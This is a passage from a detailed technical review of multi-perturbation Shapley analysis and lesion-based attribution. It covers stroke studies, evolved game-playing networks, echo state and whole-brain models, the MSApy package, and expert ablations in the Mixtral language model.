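- Lesion symptom correlation correlates the damage in each region with the score.
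- Lesion-symptom mapping compares the scores of patients with and without a lesion, one region at a time.
- Multi-area pattern prediction trains a predictor on all regions and measures how much its error grows when one region is left out of the data.
- MSA used sampled orderings and, in most simulations, a regression tree. This predictor repeatedly splits the patients into groups according to the damage in one region.

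The first two are univariate and the other two multivariate. Accuracy is the share of regions that a method correctly classified as a source or not a source. Zavaglia and colleagues also calculated what share of the total contribution a method assigned to the wrong regions, labelled "misplaced" in the table:

| Simulated function | Mapping: accuracy | MSA: accuracy | Mapping: misplaced | MSA: misplaced |
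|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region, binary | 48% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| One region, graded | 46% | 95% | 87% | 7% |
| Synergistic pair, binary | 35% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Redundant pair, binary | 47% | 93% | 86% | 12% |
| Synergistic pair, graded | 33% | 59% | 87% | 18% |
| Redundant pair, graded | 33% | 64% | 87% | 19% |
| BA39 and BA44, redundant, graded | 29% | 33% | 89% | 20% |

Lesion symptom correlation did worse than lesion-symptom mapping in most of these tests. Multi-area pattern prediction performed much like MSA, but required more computing.

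The perfect scores come from a very easy test. In a binary single-region model, the simulated deficit is an exact copy of one of the 41 variables given to the predictor. A regression tree can remove all error by splitting the patients on that variable, so every other region gets zero. The test is still informative about lesion-symptom mapping, which had the same variable available but flagged about 21 irrelevant regions along with the right one.

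In the last row, MSA's accuracy of 33% means that it flagged about 27 of the 39 irrelevant regions. But together these received only 20% of the credit, an average of less than 1% each, while lesion-symptom mapping gave the wrong regions 89%. A sensible cut-off would remove many of MSA's false discoveries, but in a real study the investigator has to choose the cut-off without knowing which discoveries are false.

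It is also surprising that MSA had low accuracy on the graded "redundant" models, because performance in them was a simple sum of two regions' contributions. Performance was the average intactness of the two regions, so losing either region lowered performance by half its maximum, whatever the state of the other. The interaction term is therefore zero, and the regions are not redundant in the usual sense. Ofir-Geva and colleagues had also used this kind of function in their validation.

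Zavaglia and colleagues chose among several versions of the multivariate methods after seeing the results. They trained the predictors for the binary models in two ways, with and without drawing extra cases of the rarer outcome, and those for the graded models in three. In each analysis they kept the most accurate version, which they could identify only because they knew the true source regions. An investigator with real patients can check how well a predictor reproduces the scores, but not whether the map is right. The accuracies for MSA are therefore best cases, although this selection cannot explain a gap as wide as 0% against 88%.

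Noise made MSA less precise. For binary redundant pairs, the misplaced share rose from 12% without noise to 23% with 10% noise and 53% with 50% noise. Accuracy stayed at 97% or 98%, partly because the researchers ignored contributions below a thousandth of the total in the noisy simulations.

The study also tested a common remedy for univariate mapping, adjusting the scores for the total size of each patient's lesion. Nachev had predicted that this would only amplify the error. But in the binary single-region models, it raised the accuracy of lesion-symptom mapping from 48% to 71% and cut the misplaced share from 88% to 26%. In the graded models, the misplaced share fell only from 87% to 83%. The remedy's success evidently depends on how damage produces the deficit, which investigators don't know.

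Zavaglia and colleagues also included pairs of regions that inhibit each other. In the binary version, performance was normal if both regions were intact or both lesioned, and pathological if only one was intact. MSA reached an accuracy of 95%, but this does not answer Sperber and Karnath, because the test measured whether MSA found the two regions, not whether it would report inhibition where none existed.

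MSA's 96% detection rate for these pairs is also odd. The pairs work like the two steering neurons of the imagined agent, so each region's exact Shapley value is zero. Small estimation errors may have moved the values away from zero, and the scoring may have counted any non-zero value as a detection. The interaction term, which is +200 in this case, would have been a better quantity to test.

### From simulated deficits to real ones

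Sperber and Umarova published their commentary within days of the study. They accepted its verdict on univariate methods but doubted that success with one or two regions would carry over to patients. To test this, they used a different multivariate method, the Lasso, which fits a weighted sum of the damage in each region while penalising the total size of the weights:

error = Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + λ × Σ |weight|

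The penalty λ sets many weights to exactly zero, so the Lasso tends to explain a deficit with few regions. Sperber and Umarova had data on 180 stroke patients and an atlas of 116 regions. They simulated a deficit that depended on a single region, either the precentral gyrus or the supramarginal gyrus, and added random noise. They then drew 120 of the 180 patients at random, mapped the deficit, and repeated this 100 times.

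On simulated data, the Lasso, a standard statistical tool, did about as well as MSA had. It identified the correct region almost perfectly when noise was low, and only occasionally added others when noise was high. Univariate correlations consistently implicated many wrong regions.

Sperber and Umarova next applied the Lasso to the same patients' real scores for selective attention and for visuoconstructive ability, the skill of copying or assembling shapes. The regions it selected varied drastically between random draws of 120 from the 180 patients, and they found no stable set for either ability. Two such draws share 80 patients on average, so the maps changed even when most of the patients were the same.

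Sperber and Umarova offer several explanations. The sample may be too small, the tests too noisy, or the abilities dependent on many regions. The atlas may cover grey matter when the cause is a severed tract. Correlated regions may also be interchangeable. In the 40-patient example, putting a weight of 100 on A, 100 on B, or 50 on each gives the same predictions and the same penalty, so small changes in a real sample can easily shift weight from one region to another.

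This experiment is good evidence that accuracy in simple simulations is a poor guide to reliability in patients. It is weaker evidence against MSA, which Sperber and Umarova did not run. The Lasso has to select regions, while MSA can spread credit among regions and averages over many bootstrap samples. But averaging can also hide instability, and some MSA results have been unstable, such as those for the motor cortex in the study by Ofir-Geva and colleagues.

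Earlier comparisons had given mixed results. As Zavaglia and colleagues recount, one group found a multivariate method systematically more accurate than univariate mapping, while another compared eight multivariate methods with five univariate ones and found neither kind clearly better. A third group, which included Sperber and Karnath, found that support vector regression shifted the apparent locations of functions along the arteries, just as univariate mapping does.

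Researchers continue to use that method partly because it takes relations between voxels into account, a reason given in both *From acute neglect to chronic constructional deficits* and *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*. This is a good reason to prefer the method to testing each voxel separately, but it doesn't show that the patients' lesions varied enough to distinguish the regions in question. In 2025, Toba and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their MSA results for the tract to the cerebellum.

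An investigator can check for the problem before running MSA by counting, for each pair of regions, the patients with damage to only one of the two. With 41 regions, there are 820 pairs. If every patient has damage to both regions in a pair or to neither, the data may still support a joint value for the two. In the 40-patient example, A and B together receive 100 under each of the four assumptions that could be built into the predictor.

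## Small artificial networks as test cases, 2022 to 2024

An investigator can choose the lesions in an artificial system, unlike in stroke patients, and can then check the analysis by tracing how the system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) urged neuroscientists to test their methods on man-made systems before relying on them for brains. Their own attempt used single lesions and worked poorly. Claus Hilgetag, a co-author of the founding paper on MSA, and his group in Hamburg then tried lesions in combination.

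### The lesioned microprocessor

Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so the simulation could track all 3,510 transistors. The chip's "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. To lesion a transistor, Jonas and Kording forced its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Their counts (which add up to one more than the number of transistors) were:

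| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors that mattered to only one game are the misleading ones, because someone who knew nothing about the chip might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Lesioning transistors in combination would help distinguish among the 1,565 that seemed not to matter. Some may do nothing while a game starts, and others may have a backup, which a second lesion could reveal. Combinations would help less with the 186. If only one game's start-up code uses a circuit, its transistors will matter only to that game, however many others the investigator lesions.

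Jonas and Kording thought that better control of the task would have helped more. If they could have made the chip repeat one arithmetic operation, for instance, the lesions would have been easier to interpret. In MSA terms, they were criticising the value function, which records only whether a game starts. The type of lesion also matters, because a transistor stuck on may disrupt its neighbours in ways that a missing one would not.

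### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag wanted a system that nobody had designed by hand but was small enough to lesion thoroughly. They evolved a network to play Space Invaders, in which the player moves a cannon from side to side, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network, which they did not lesion, compressed each frame of the game into six numbers. The evolved network received the numbers for two frames at a time, because a single frame does not show which way a shot is moving. Its six output neurons, one for each possible action (including "no action"), competed to determine the agent's next move.

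The evolutionary algorithm changed the network's wiring as well as its connection strengths. It was slightly more likely to remove a connection than to add one, which kept the network sparse. Fakhar and Hilgetag ran it 32 times and kept the best network, which had 19 neurons and 51 working connections.

This network averaged 337 points a game, compared with 148 for random play. It averaged 175 when it received noise instead of the game, and 129 when the researchers shuffled its connection strengths. It was still a weak player compared with people, who average 1,652. The researchers had selected it for a score of 1,300, which must have depended a lot on luck. Because scores vary so much between games, the researchers averaged every score in the lesion experiments over 16 games.

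The researchers lesioned a connection by stopping it from passing on signals, and a neuron by doing this to all its incoming and outgoing connections. The remaining connections kept their strengths, so the network could not adapt. For the single-lesion analysis, they collected 512 scores for each of the 70 elements. For MSA, they sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which produced about 70,000 lesion patterns. This took about 1.1 million games, roughly twice as many as the single-lesion analysis.

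The two methods gave different answers (input neurons have negative numbers):

| | Single lesions | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| Most important neurons | −1 and −9 | 0 |
| Neurons that hindered play | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Most important connection | From 0 to itself | From 0 to itself |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | Little effect | Large negative value |

The single-lesion results also seemed contradictory. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, but removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

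### How one cut did more harm than eleven

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 drives it strongly, but neuron 0 also inhibits itself. In the intact network, this self-inhibition lets the other outputs, often neuron 4, determine the action. Neuron 4 depends on input neuron −1, which tends to be less active when neuron −4 is more active.

Without the self-connection, nothing restrains neuron 0. At some moments in the game, neuron 4 fades while the input from −4 pushes neuron 0 up. "No action" then wins the competition, and the agent does nothing while the aliens shoot at it. The four possible combinations are:

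| Connection from −4 to 0 | Neuron 0's connection to itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal play |
| Intact | Cut | The agent freezes |
| Cut | Intact | Normal play |
| Cut | Cut | Normal play |

Removing neuron 0 entirely is harmless because it cuts both connections at once. The self-connection is needed only to counteract the input from −4.

This pattern matches the idealised version of Sprague's cats, with the self-connection in place of the cortex and the input from −4 in place of the colliculus. With normal play scored as 100 and freezing as 0, the Shapley values (50 and −50) and the interaction term (+100) are also the same. The network shows that competition between outputs, with a single inhibitory connection, is enough to produce a Sprague effect in a system that cannot learn or recover.

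Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that the arrangement is wasteful, because evolution could have removed the harmful input instead of adding a connection to cancel it. They found it in a single network of 19 neurons, and it is unknown how often larger networks contain similar arrangements.

The mechanism explains the values of the two connections better than it explains the value of neuron 0. Lesioning whole neurons cannot produce the pattern in which the agent froze, because neuron 0 always keeps its self-connection while it is intact. Neuron 0's high value must therefore come from what happens when other neurons are missing.

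The study also has no independent ranking of the elements to judge the two methods against. Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-lesion ranking biased, but they compare it with the ranking from MSA. The better evidence against single lesions is that they gave conflicting results for neuron 0 and its self-connection, a conflict the researchers resolved by examining the network's activity. MSA helped by drawing attention to the input from −4, which single lesions had given little importance.

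Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret each value as a share of the intact network's 337 points, so a value of 80 would be about 24% of its performance. This assumes that the network scores nothing when every element is lesioned. That is true if it then always chooses "no action", but if it fired constantly, it would earn some points by luck.

### Searching for more paradoxical effects

To find other pairs like this one, the researchers estimated the interaction term for all 1,275 pairs of connections. Each pair requires several MSA calculations, so they sampled 100 orderings instead of 1,000. The self-connection and the input from −4 had by far the strongest synergy. A few other pairs were strongly redundant, and most interactions were tiny.

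They then looked for pairs that met a formal definition of the paradoxical lesion effect, in which element i contributes negatively when element j is lesioned and positively when j is intact. (One sentence in the paper reverses these conditions, but the formula is clear.) They applied the definition only to pairs whose interaction terms were more than two standard deviations from the mean.

Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary and affects how many paradoxical effects they find. If the interaction terms followed a bell curve, about 58 of the 1,275 pairs would pass it even if every term were just sampling error. The many smaller effects they report are therefore much less certain than the main one, which they confirmed by following the neurons' activity.

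The definition is also a little too strict. In the idealised table, the input from −4 contributes −100 when the self-connection is cut but exactly 0 when it is intact, so it fails the second condition. The idealised version of Sprague's cats fails for the same reason. The real network met the definition because the estimated contribution was slightly above zero, but with only 100 orderings, the sign of such a small value could be due to chance.

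### Changes in activity supported the wrong ranking

Neuroscientists often judge the effect of a lesion by how much it changes functional connectivity, the correlations between the activity of different parts of the brain. Fakhar and Hilgetag tested this measure in their network by calculating the correlations between all its neurons, lesioning one element at a time, and adding up the absolute changes.

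Larger changes went with lower scores after the same lesion, but the size of the change was unrelated to the element's Shapley value. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that such measurements can give false confidence in a single-lesion ranking, because two kinds of evidence appear to agree.

The comparison favours single lesions, though, because both the changes in correlation and the single-lesion scores came from networks with one element missing, which made them likely to agree. A fairer test for MSA would average the change in functional connectivity over many lesion patterns, as MSA does with performance. The result still shows that agreement between activity and single-lesion scores does not guarantee a correct ranking.

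### What a unit does and what it contributes

Jonas and Kording had already shown with a microprocessor that activity can be misleading. The switching rate of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as the firing of a visual neuron might. But the researchers knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness.

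Kording and the Hamburg group then jointly studied how much a unit's recorded activity reveals about its contribution to a network's output, in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024).

For this they needed contributions that could change over time. In earlier studies, v(S) was one number, such as a game score. Here it was the network's whole output signal, with a value for each time step. A unit's marginal contribution is then the difference between two signals, and averaging over orderings gives

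contribution of i at time t = average of [output with i at time t − output without i at time t]

Each time step is in effect a separate game, but all the games use the same lesions, so the extra detail requires no further experiments. At every step the contributions add up to the output of the intact network, provided the fully lesioned network outputs zero. (In 2025, researchers extended the idea to images and other complex outputs, calling the results Shapley modes.)

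The researchers began with an imaginary neuron that received 30 waves of different heights and frequencies. When the neuron only added them up, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave itself. When the neuron doubled the sum, each contribution was twice as large as its wave. When the neuron passed the sum through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the contributions no longer had the same shape as the waves.

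An example with two inputs shows why. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the output is tanh(1), or 0.76, all of it from the first input. If the second input rises to 3 while the first stays at 1, the output is tanh(4), or just under 1. The first input now raises the output by 0.76 if it is added first, but by only 0.004 if it is added second, because the neuron is then close to its limit. Its contribution is the average of the two, 0.38, which is half what it was before even though the input has not changed.

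### A recurrent network and its silent contributor

Fakhar and colleagues then turned to an echo state network. This is a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the weights of the readout, which combines the activity of the internal units into an output:

output(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + w₃₆x₃₆(t)

Here x is the activity of a unit, w is its readout weight, and a constant term is left out. The 36-unit network learned to continue the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic signal that never quite repeats. After training, it generated the signal using only its own output as feedback.

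A unit's contribution to the output often did not resemble its activity. Unit 32 was nearly silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed a great deal. Contributions rose and fell with activity in some units, moved in the opposite direction in others, and were uncorrelated with activity in still others. The researchers compared one unit of each kind and found that the three had very similar activity but widely different contributions.

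They attribute this partly to the readout. Unit 22 had the largest readout weight, and its contribution varied a lot even though its activity varied little. Unit 12 had the smallest weight and showed the reverse.

This part of the result is unsurprising, because a large weight turns a small activity into a large share of the output. Someone who knew the weights could calculate w × x for each unit without any lesions, and those products would also add up to the output. A fixed weight can scale a signal or reverse its sign, but it cannot remove a perfect correlation. The units with no correlation are therefore more interesting. Their contributions differ from w × x because lesioning a unit changes what the other units do.

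The procedure also adds to the difference, because Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout after every lesion. Without retraining, even small lesions stopped the network from working, as they show in an earlier version of the paper, *When Neural Activity Fails to Reveal Causal Contributions* (2023). As in the work on choosing inputs for a classifier, the retrained readout could partly make up for missing units, so the values do not measure how much a finished network depends on each unit.

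The signal is also chaotic, so small disturbances grow, and a lesion may throw the output out of step with the original. A unit could then appear to contribute strongly at a late time step only because the two signals have drifted apart. The researchers tested a second network, with 100 units, that produced regular waves at a requested frequency, and again found that activity and contribution differed. Regular waves do not magnify small disturbances in the same way, although a shift in timing would still count as a contribution.

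Fakhar and colleagues repeated the analysis of the first network 50 times with different random seeds, and the relation between readout weights and contributions held each time. According to the earlier version of the paper, the seeds were for MSA, so the repeats show that MSA sampled enough orderings, but not how common the pattern is among other networks.

These experiments are good evidence that activity alone is not enough to infer contribution. They cannot show how large the error is in studies of real brains, where investigators usually know neither the equivalent of the readout weights nor what happens to the signal downstream. Fakhar and colleagues suspected that activity and contribution diverge more with each layer of a deep network, up to some limit, but had not tested this.

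### From wiring to influence

The same approach can measure how much one unit influences another. The investigator treats the activity of a target unit as the output, lesions combinations of the other units, and repeats the process for every target. In *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks*, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag (2022) compared these influences with the network's wiring. The strength of a connection was a poor guide to influence in a network tuned well for its task, whereas influence followed the wiring in a badly tuned one. The network had few connections for its size, but every unit could influence the others, according to an abstract on the seminar site World Wide.

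The group later applied this to models of whole brains. In *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025) divided the human cortex into 219 regions and took the connections between them from scans of 70 healthy people. They used an equation for each region to model how it responded to its inputs. For every target region, they sampled 1,000 lesion combinations per source and repeated the analysis ten times, for a total of about 480 million virtual lesions in one experiment. Including all variations and controls, they ran about 7.2 billion.

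Fakhar and colleagues measured a region's influence by how much its contribution to the target varied over time. Influence reached well beyond directly connected regions but faded after about six to eight steps. The most influential regions were the densely interconnected hubs known as the "rich club", including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex. Some pairs of hubs strongly influenced each other despite weak direct connections, which Fakhar and colleagues explain by the many indirect routes between the hubs.

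Influence between directly connected regions closely followed the strength of their connection (correlation 0.95), unlike in the well-tuned echo state network. Replacing the regions' linear equations with tanh or with a model of brain oscillations barely changed the map of influence. The researchers suggest that this may be because all regions in each model obeyed the same equation, and that more varied regions would weaken the link between influence and connection strength.

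A simple formula for how noise spreads through a network explained 99.7% of the variation in the influence map. The main simulation was also a linear network driven by noise, which makes the close fit less surprising. The formula also did well on the wiring of 29 areas of the macaque cortex, with a correlation of 0.92, but poorly on 112 regions of the mouse brain, where the correlation was 0.21.

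How far these results apply to real brains depends on the models, which matched recorded brain activity only loosely. The correlation between simulated and measured functional connectivity was 0.23 for the linear model and 0.35 for the oscillating one. Fakhar and colleagues also call the influences "optimal", arguing from game theory that Shapley values describe an equilibrium in which every region has as much influence as it can get. But the simulated regions do not adjust anything to gain influence, so it is safer to treat the results as measurements of influence in a model with fixed wiring.

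### The Python package

The echo state and whole-brain studies of 2024 and 2025 used MSApy, an open Python package that Kayson Fakhar and Shrey Dixit first released in 2021. It works with any system that a computer can lesion and score. The user supplies a list of elements and a function that takes a set of lesioned elements and returns the system's performance. For the A, B, C system, the whole analysis would look like this:

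```python
from msapy import msa

def score(lesioned):
    if "C" in lesioned or ("A" in lesioned and "B" in lesioned):
        return 0
    return 100

table, scores, lesion_effects = msa.interface(
    elements=["A", "B", "C"],
    n_permutations=1000,
    objective_function=score,
    multiprocessing_method="joblib",
    n_parallel_games=-1,
    random_seed=1,
)
```

The package then runs estimated MSA. It lists each distinct coalition that occurs in the random orderings, works out which elements to lesion for each one, and passes those elements to the user's function. It returns a table of each element's marginal contribution in each ordering.

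In this example, 1,000 orderings require only eight scores, because three elements have eight lesion patterns. The estimate for A would typically be within about 1.2 of the exact value, 16.7. Fixing the random seed makes the result reproducible.

The package scores each coalition only once, so a user whose scores vary by chance should average several runs inside the scoring function, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with their 16 games. Sampling more orderings reduces the sampling error, but in a small system the extra orderings reuse the same noisy scores. Calculating an interaction term requires three analyses, one for each Shapley value in the formula.

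The scoring function usually takes most of the computing time. Lesion patterns do not depend on one another, so the package can score many of them in parallel with joblib or Ray, two standard Python tools. This is faster but does not reduce the number of patterns to score, and an analysis as large as the whole-brain study still requires a computing cluster.

The package has been tested on Python 3.9 to 3.11. Its developers plan to add more estimation methods, support for graphics processors, and ready-made scoring functions, and to improve the documentation and tests. EBRAINS, a European infrastructure for brain research, lists the package in its tool catalogue as *MSA*. For the whole-brain work, the group released a separate library, YANAT, which calculates influence maps and some of the simpler communication models that the researchers compared with those maps.

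## Classifiers, a language model and an image generator, 2025 to 2026

After the small test networks, Dixit and colleagues applied MSA to three types of network built for practical use: a handwritten-digit classifier, the language model Mixtral 8x7B, and a face-image generator. *Beyond Feature Attribution* (2024), a master's thesis at the University of Hamburg, had already described experiments on the same three networks and makes a few claims that the later paper does not.

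### One value for every output

Each of these networks produces many numbers. A digit classifier gives ten scores, one per digit, and an image generator gives a brightness for every pixel. An investigator could reduce the output to one number before computing Shapley values, but would then not know which part of the output each element affects.

Dixit and colleagues instead apply the Shapley formula to each output separately, as the echo state study had done for each time step. An element's contributions to all the outputs make up its Shapley mode. The mode has the same dimensions as the network's output, so the mode of a filter in an image generator is an image.

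Suppose a generator has two filters, F and G, and produces an image of three pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lesioned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only F intact | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Only G intact | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Both intact | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Shapley mode of F | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley mode of G | 0 | 60 | 10 |

F is solely responsible for the first pixel and G for the second. Either can produce the third, so they share the credit. The two modes add up to the intact image, pixel by pixel. A single value for total brightness would be 50 for F and 70 for G, which would not show that they work on different parts of the picture.

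Shapley values are additive, so summing the values in an element's mode gives its contribution to any sum of the outputs, such as total brightness. Accuracy is not such a sum. A classifier's answer is the digit with the highest score, so a neuron that raises all ten scores by the same amount has a large mode but never changes the answer. Measuring a neuron's contribution to accuracy requires using accuracy as the value function.

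### Regularised and unregularised classifiers

The digit classifier had 200 hidden neurons, and Dixit and colleagues trained it in three ways, once without regularisation and twice with it. Regularisation limits how closely a network fits its training examples, usually by adding a penalty for large weights to the error that training minimises.

To compare how widely the three networks spread their computation, they used an index based on entropy. In its standard normalised form, entropy is calculated from each element's share of the total contribution, p:

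D = −Σ p × log(p) / log(N)

D is 1 when all N elements contribute equally and 0 when one element contributes everything, so it runs in the opposite direction to the localisation index L that Aharonov-Barki and colleagues introduced in 2000. For a network of 200 neurons in which some contribute equally and the rest nothing, the two indices compare as follows:

| Neurons that contribute | Entropy index D | Localisation index L |
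|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 |

Here, a network in which four out of five neurons do nothing has a D of 0.70, which sounds fairly distributed. The index works better for comparing networks of the same size than for judging a single network.

Sampling error also inflates D. Shares have to be positive, so negative contributions must be handled somehow, most simply by taking absolute values. Errors above and below zero then no longer cancel. If 40 neurons contribute 0.025 each and the other 160 get spurious values of 0.002 or −0.002, D rises from 0.70 to 0.86.

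Dixit and colleagues found that regularisation concentrates the computation in a few hubs. A direct test, which does not depend on any index, supports this. When they removed the 40 neurons with the highest contributions, the regularised networks fell to chance, about 10% for ten digits, while the unregularised network still got about 50% right. (Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, had similarly destroyed the accuracy of a large image classifier by removing its 30 top filters.)

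A likely reason is that a penalty on weights causes training to shrink a neuron's weights towards zero if the neuron does little to reduce errors. The "hubs" of a regularised network may then be nearly all the neurons that still function, so removing 40 of them would leave little of the network working. Without a penalty, spare neurons can stay active and partly compensate for those removed.

The same reasoning would explain why, as *Beyond Feature Attribution* reports, a neuron's importance shows no correlation with its weights in networks without regularisation. Training starts from random weights, and without a penalty on large weights, a neuron can keep large ones that do nothing useful. With a penalty, a large weight tends to persist only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty, so size becomes a better guide to importance. Engineers often shrink a network by deleting the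 parts with the smallest weights, assuming these matter least. MSA therefore has most to add for unregularised networks, where weight size is not a reliable ranking of importance.

### The experts of Mixtral

Mixtral 8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight subnetworks called experts, and a router selects two of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). The model has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token, according to Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Dixit and colleagues give the total as 56 billion, the number the model's name suggests (8 × 7), but the actual total is lower because the experts share the rest of the network.

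Dixit and colleagues treated the 256 experts as elements, sampled 1,000 orderings, and estimated each expert's contribution to nine tasks. One expert in layer 1, near the input, stood out, and removing it alone cost the model 16 points. They also removed experts in order of rank and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems stated in words:

| Experts removed | Result on GSM8K |
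|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked | Accuracy rose |
| The five lowest | Accuracy fell |
| The 70 lowest | Accuracy fell by 14 points |
| The 40 highest | Accuracy fell to nothing |

Removing 70 low-ranked experts, more than a quarter of the total, thus did about as much harm as removing one top expert. The ranking clearly carries some information. The 40 highest-ranked experts include the one whose removal alone does so much damage, so a more demanding test would keep that expert and remove the next 40.

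### An expert that every task needs

Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same expert by a different method in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. They were studying massive activations, a few internal values in language models that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the rest, and traced them to a handful of "super experts". Mixtral has one, expert 3 in layer 1. Its largest output was 5,600, while no other expert in the model exceeded 302.

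Su and colleagues then removed it from the base version of Mixtral and ran nine benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.3% to 24.3%. Scores on the other benchmarks fell by 9 to 25 points, so a drop of 16 points is consistent with their results. Removing one randomly chosen expert had almost no effect on average over five draws.

They worked out why most fully in another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has three super experts among 6,144:

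1. The routers send the first token of a text to the super experts with exceptionally high scores.
2. The super experts produce extreme outputs for this token, which the network adds to its running representation of the text and carries forward through the later layers.
3. In those layers, the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on the others, directs much of its weight to the first token. Such a token is called an attention sink. It often means little in itself, but the model depends on having somewhere to put this weight.
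4. Without the super experts, the sinks lose around 90% of their attention, and the whole pattern of attention shifts.

In tests of mathematical reasoning, Qwen3 without its super experts repeated itself until it reached the maximum length in nearly every answer.

An expert can have a very high value for arithmetic without doing any arithmetic, because it supports a mechanism that the whole model relies on. Similarly, the 1,560 transistors that each stopped all three games from starting when disabled were not devoted to any of the games. Comparing tasks helps identify such experts, since an expert that is essential to every task is unlikely to serve one in particular, but only the further experiments revealed the attention sinks.

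This expert is also poor evidence that many experts need to be lesioned at once, because it can be identified by lesioning it alone or by checking the size of its output. MSA should do better than single lesions when experts can replace one another, and a complete ranking by single lesions would show how much better. Dixit and colleagues don't report one, although it would require only 256 lesion patterns plus the intact model.

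### How harmless experts add up

Small gains are common, which partly explains why removing the lowest-ranked expert helped while removing the five lowest hurt. In Su and colleagues' test, removing a random expert raised the GSM8K score from 57.3% to 58.2%. The benchmark has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 57% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The difference between two scores is somewhat more precise because the same model answers the same problems before and after a lesion, but a gain of a point or less is still weak evidence of improvement.

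Removing experts may also produce real gains. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, found that models with some experts removed occasionally do slightly better than intact ones. They attribute this to the loss of experts that add only noise to the task.

Redundancy can account for the rest. Suppose five experts can each perform a certain step alone, and removing all five lowers performance by 5 points. Removing only one has no effect, though random variation may make it look like an improvement. Each expert has a Shapley value of 1, which is low but positive, and the five values add up to the full loss. In this case the ranking is right about the group, and the result of removing a single expert is misleading.

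Removing several experts together can also do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, because a mixture-of-experts layer combines the outputs of several experts for each token. Tseng and colleagues account for this by estimating the squared error from removing a set of experts. If two experts each contribute an output of size 1 to the same token, removing one causes an error of up to 1 and removing both causes an error of up to 2, so the squared errors are up to 1 and 4. Adding the squared errors from removing each expert alone would give only 2. The remaining 2 is an interaction between the experts, which arises only when the router selects both for the same token.

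They measured these interactions in models with up to 122 billion parameters. On average, the terms for pairs were a third as large as those for single experts, but there are many more pairs. Including the pair terms when choosing which experts to remove gave the best results most often, and the advantage was largest when they removed 40% or 50% of the experts. At those levels, their method had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods, against 2.42 for the next best. This is good evidence that scores for individual experts become less reliable as more experts are removed.

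Unlike the interaction term in MSA, the interactions in Tseng and colleagues' method are calculated from the activity of the intact model. They lesion experts only after choosing which ones to remove. When an expert is removed, the router can select the next-best one instead. If that expert is removed too, the router has to use one further down its list, which is another reason why removing five experts can hurt performance when removing one does not.

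### Nine days on one processor

The analysis of Mixtral took under nine days on a single A100, a processor commonly used for AI. A thousand orderings of 256 experts produce at most about 256,000 coalitions, which works out to about three seconds per coalition.

That is very little time for a language model. Janati and colleagues measured 40 milliseconds per token for a compressed version of Mixtral on the same type of processor, or about 75 tokens in three seconds. Processing many questions in parallel would allow more tokens, but the tasks must still have been short. They could not have included the whole GSM8K test, with its more than a thousand worked solutions. The ranking therefore comes from much lighter tests than GSM8K, where the removals look so striking, and to that extent it generalised well.

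For a task about countries, Dixit and colleagues give the number of countries as 20 in one place and 30 in another. Either way, the test is short enough that its scores are coarse, since one answer changes the score by 0.05 with 20 questions or 0.033 with 30.

An average expert's contribution is far smaller than this. The intact model's scores were no higher than 0.878, and the contributions to a task sum to the intact score minus the score with every expert lesioned. The average contribution of the 256 experts is therefore at most 0.878/256, or 0.0034. Whether 1,000 orderings can measure something so small depends on how much an expert's marginal contribution varies from one ordering to the next:

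| Assumed standard deviation of the marginal contribution | Typical error after 1,000 orderings | Error as a share of 0.0034 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0006 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 0.0016 | 46% |
| 0.10 | 0.0032 | 92% |

The middle row assumes that restoring an expert typically changes one answer in 20. Under this assumption, even if all the experts were equally valuable, the highest of the 256 estimates would be around 0.008 and the lowest around −0.001, so some experts would seem important and others slightly harmful. Removing the layer 1 expert does enough damage to show that it is important. But the order of the experts in the middle and at the bottom could be due to chance, and the "five lowest" may be ordinary experts whose estimates happened to come out low.

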